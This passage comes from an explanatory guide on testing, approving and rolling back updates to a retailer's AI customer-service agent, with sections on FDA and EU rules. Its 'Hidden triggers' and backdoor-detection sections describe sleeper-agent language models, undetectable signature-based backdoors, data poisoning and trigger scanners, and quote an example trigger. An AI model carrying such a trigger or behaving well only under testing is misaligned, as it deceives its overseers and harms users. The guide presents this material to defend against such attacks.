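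In practice, checks often raise false alarms on the same updates. For example, a normal update that changes a model's chat template might trigger two behavioral tests. If the second test flagged half of the normal updates that the first had flagged, about 250 false alarms would remain alongside the four real ones, and only 1.6% of alarms would be real.

Several checks can also miss the same attack if they all depend on one account. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account may be able to write the release notes, sign the release and upload it. The release notes, the signature and the publisher's name would all look right, but they would amount to one piece of evidence. Comparing the package with its source and recording its network connections in a trial installation give the company evidence that the attacker can't fake just by controlling the account.

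### Setting limits before the test

The daily test and the approval test need different standards of proof. The daily test raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that something got worse. If the retailer used the same rule for approval, a small test would approve almost any change. The daily test of 100 requests, for example, usually misses a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%.

Before approving a new version, the retailer should require good evidence that it is acceptable. If the retailer considers an error rate of 12% too high, it could send 1,550 test requests and approve the model only if the model makes at most 164 errors (10.6%). A model with a true error rate of 12% would then pass less than 5% of the time, while one still at 10% would pass about 79% of the time. Sending more requests would let the retailer approve more good models without approving more bad ones.

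A problem that affects a small group may barely change the average. If 5% of customers write in Spanish and the error rate on their messages rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%. The retailer needs a separate limit, and enough test messages, for each group it cares about.

A team should write down its limits for accepting a change before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, someone who wants the update could decide afterwards that a result outside them is close enough. Rerunning a failed test until it passes also weakens the limits, because each extra attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

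### Ten small declines

Suppose the fraud classifier catches 90% of fraudulent messages, and each of its next ten updates catches 1% less fraud than the version before. If the retailer compares each update only with its predecessor and tolerates a 3% decline, it will accept all ten. The share of fraud caught after the tenth is

$$90\% \times 0.99^{10} \approx 81.4\%$$

so the classifier has lost almost a tenth of its performance without failing a test. If the retailer had also compared every update with the original version and allowed a total decline of 3%, it would have rejected the fourth update.

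Comparing with the original also makes the decline easier to see. On a fresh sample of 1,000 fraudulent messages, the measured rate typically varies by about one percentage point by chance. That is as large as the effect of a single update, but the total decline of 8.6 points would be obvious.

Medical statisticians call a gradual decline in performance over a series of approved updates bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated rules for approving such a series. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules that didn't control the overall error rate, while rules that did control it kept the decline in check and still approved most of the useful updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error control is limited by its assumption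 that the data stays the same over time. Hospitals' patients change, and so do fraudsters' methods.

The retailer should therefore keep the original classifier and run it on recent messages, rather than rely on its old score. If the original now catches only 80% of fraud because the fraud has changed, a new version that catches 85% is an improvement, even though the original used to catch 90%. With a hosted model, this is possible only until the provider retires the old version. Before then, the retailer can run a large set of recent messages through the old model and save its answers, but the saved set will gradually go out of date.

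### Advance approval in medicine

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, because a manufacturer that needed a new application for every update would rarely update its software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when they apply to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

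- A description of the planned changes, which should be few and specific. Retraining a model on new data of the same kind is an example.
- A protocol for making and testing each change, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the tests deal with those risks.

Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which protects against bio-creep. They should also keep the test data away from the people developing the model. If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

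A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which means the company may not sell it and the FDA can seize it.

The FDA finalized the guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. A plan still needs the same three parts, according to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how regulators could adopt such plans.

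These plans work best when the manufacturer controls the updates. A device built on another company's hosted model can change when that company updates the model. In a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, published on August 18, 2026, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA makes clear that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, whoever supplies the model.

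Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes another proposal in the FDA's paper, under which model developers could give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. Comments closed on October 19. The FDA's paper is nonbinding and doesn't change the agency's policy, so medicine doesn't yet have an established answer to the retailer's problem either.

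### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include some medical devices and systems that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in that assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company may take on the provider's legal duties.

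In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers a recruiting tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment covered it. Schnurr notes that this gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly in that assessment.

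He also describes a hospital with four connected AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and the other three use that estimate directly or indirectly. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the system that monitors patients after surgery sets its alarm thresholds from the same estimates, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has had a substantial modification when each is judged separately.

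If the retailer updates its fraud classifier to a better one that scores all messages slightly higher, the existing threshold of 0.8 will flag more honest customers. The retailer has to test the whole agent with the new classifier and may need to choose a new threshold.

The EU has postponed these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on July 8, 2026 and published on July 24, says that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

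### A change plan for the retailer

The retailer's customer-service agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but the retailer can still write its own plan:

| Change | What the retailer approves in advance |
|---|---|
| Small update to a package | Accept after the usual wait and tests, if it adds no dependency, install script or file that runs automatically |
| Retrained fraud classifier | Accept if the expected workflow signed it and the whole agent stays within its limits against both the previous and the original version |
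| New wording in a tool description | Nothing; a person reads every change |
| New hosted model | Nothing; every new model gets a limited trial |
| Any change that needs a new permission | Nothing; two people have to agree |

An attacker who knows the plan will try to make a malicious change look like one the retailer accepts automatically. For instance, the npm worm of November 2025 published its infected packages as the smallest kind of update. The conditions for automatic acceptance should therefore depend on the new version's contents, not its version number or release notes.

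### Hidden triggers

Limits on behavior can cover only the situations the retailer tests. If 1,000 test messages produce no failures, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar messages would cause a failure, but an attacker can choose a message unlike any of those tested.

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger. A four-word trigger drawn from a list of 10,000 words has $10^{16}$ possible forms. Testing a million of them every day for a century would cover about four in every million. The trigger can also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave helpfully during testing but harmfully in a certain context, such as when the system prompt mentions a particular year.

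Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company later sells applicants a service that changes a few unimportant digits in their applications, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model always approves them.

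Their most general method uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. Nobody can forge a signature without the attacker's key, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing several working triggers doesn't help anyone make another. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which the retailer already relies on when it checks who published a file.

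This guarantee covers people who can only send the model inputs, such as the retailer with its hosted model. Someone who had the weights might notice the added part. For two simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that can't be found even with the weights and training data. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data, but replaces its starting random numbers with chosen ones that look random. These proofs assume certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. They don't cover the transformer networks behind today's language models.

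The paper considers three ways to disable a backdoor without finding it:

- The client can train the model a little more, but the signature backdoors can survive this.
- The client can add random noise to each input, which works only if the noise is large enough to disrupt the trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design around it.
- The client can verify the whole training run, including the random numbers.

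If a retailer hires a company to fine-tune its classifier, the retailer should choose the random seed. If the company chooses it, an auditor could repeat the training, get exactly the same weights, and still miss a backdoor.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Many attackers can't edit a model's weights and can only add bad examples to its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that these attackers can't hide a backdoor the way attackers who edit weights can, if only the examples' labels carry the secret rule. The training program has to learn the rule from labeled examples, so a defender with the same number of examples could run the same program and learn it too. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's own training would fail.

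Experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a rule that is cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof assumes the defender already has enough examples labeled as triggering or not triggering the backdoor. The retailer probably wouldn't have them until after an attack. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who can write the weights directly, for example after taking over the publisher's account.

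Other researchers search for triggers without any examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produce the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would get the same result about one time in 18. If only 5 in 10,000 models had backdoors, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every four or five correct ones.

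*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identifies triggers from the weights without running the model. The method ranked part of the trigger above every other token in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on all eight models trained to evade it. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each of those models' weights, but something else ranked higher overall.

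Some methods get close to a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that misbehaves when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next.

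The retailer could run such a scan on each new version of its classifier, if the scan supports that type of model. A detected trigger would be a strong reason to investigate, but a clean result would provide only limited reassurance, especially if an attacker knew which scanner the retailer used. The retailer couldn't run any of these scans on a hosted model, because it wouldn't have the weights.

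The retailer therefore has to limit what a hidden trigger could do. If a secret phrase made the classifier ignore fraud, the limits on the refund tool would still cap the loss. An update that would raise those limits deserves more suspicion than one that slightly changes the error rate.

### Limited trials

A new version that has passed its tests can still fail with real customers. The FDA's discussion paper mentions shadow deployment, in which a medical device runs in a live workflow without affecting patient care. The retailer could do the same by sending each customer's message to both the old and new models and showing the customer only the old model's reply. The gateway would let the new model look up orders but would log its refund requests without carrying them out. Staff could then examine the cases where the models disagree.

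A shadow trial is less useful for long conversations. After the first reply, the customer is responding to the old model, so the retailer can't tell how the conversation would have gone with the new one. The retailer can then give the new model to a small share of customers. It should choose them at random, keep each customer on one model throughout, and have staff approve every refund the new model requests.

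The length of the trial depends on which failures the retailer wants to catch. Suppose it handles 2,000 conversations a day and gives 5% of them, or 100, to the new model. If the model makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one after $n$ conversations is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

After a week, or 700 conversations, this is about 50%. After 30 days, it is about 95%.

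The retailer should decide beforehand what ends the trial early, such as a single refund request for more than the customer paid. The trial should also have an end date, after which the agent returns to the old version unless someone has approved the new one. Otherwise, a forgotten trial could become permanent without approval.

A limited trial is for changes that look legitimate but have uncertain effects. A package with an unexplained install script belongs in an isolated container, because in a trial with even one real customer, the script could steal that customer's conversation.

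### Rolling back

To restore a file, the retailer puts back the stored copy and checks its digest. It should restore a combination of parts that it has tested together, because an old classifier and a new threshold, or an old package and a new configuration file, may never have run together.

The old version may also have a known flaw. If the retailer had installed the new release to fix a vulnerability that attackers were exploiting, going back would expose it to those attacks again. The retailer might have to turn off the affected feature until a better release appears.

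Restoring a component doesn't undo what it did. The retailer still has to correct false refunds, tell affected customers and replace stolen keys. It should therefore keep a log that records which model, prompt and software version the agent used for each refund.

With a hosted model, rollback is simple while the old snapshot is still available, because the retailer only has to change the model name in its requests. After the provider retires the snapshot, the retailer has to choose something else:

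| Option | When it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The same model on another platform | If that platform retires it later | The software around the model may differ |
| The second approved model | If the retailer has kept its tests up to date | It may need its own prompt and limits |
| A stored open-weight model on rented GPUs | If the retailer has already set it up | It may be less capable, and someone has to run it |
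| The new version with staff approving every refund | If its faults are tolerable | Customers wait longer |
| Staff instead of the agent | Always, for a while | It is slow and expensive |

The quickest response is often to stop automatic refunds and let staff handle them while engineers switch to the second model. The retailer should practice the switch, for example by sending the second model a few conversations every week. Otherwise, it might discover during an emergency that the second model has changed, or that its account can't handle enough requests. The second model should also have a different provider and retirement date from the main one.

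The retailer also has to finish its trial early enough to leave time for a rollback. With 60 days' notice, it could run a 30-day trial, switch all its customers, and still have up to a month to go back. With two weeks' notice, it would have to give the new model about 11% of conversations to reach 3,000 before the old one disappeared, leaving no time to go back.

### Writing the new baseline

When the retailer approves a change, it writes a new version of its manifest and keeps the old one. The new version records the new digest or model ID, the answers to the five questions, the test and trial results, any new permissions, and the names of the two people who approved the change. If someone later discovers that an attacker controlled the publisher's account that week, the retailer can find every approval that relied on that account.

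The approval should apply only to the exact version the retailer tested. For a file, the digest ensures this. For a hosted model, the retailer can take a behavioral fingerprint during the trial and another on the first day of full use, then check that they match.

The retailer also needs a new set of test answers from the approved version, and new border inputs if it uses them for monitoring.

Monitoring software should never replace the approved baseline with recent results by itself, because that would hide a gradual change.

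The original reference should move much less often than the baseline. The retailer might replace it once a year, or when the agent's job changes so much that the old tests no longer make sense. Before the retailer replaces it, someone should measure the total change since it was set, and the people who approve the new reference should sign that figure too.
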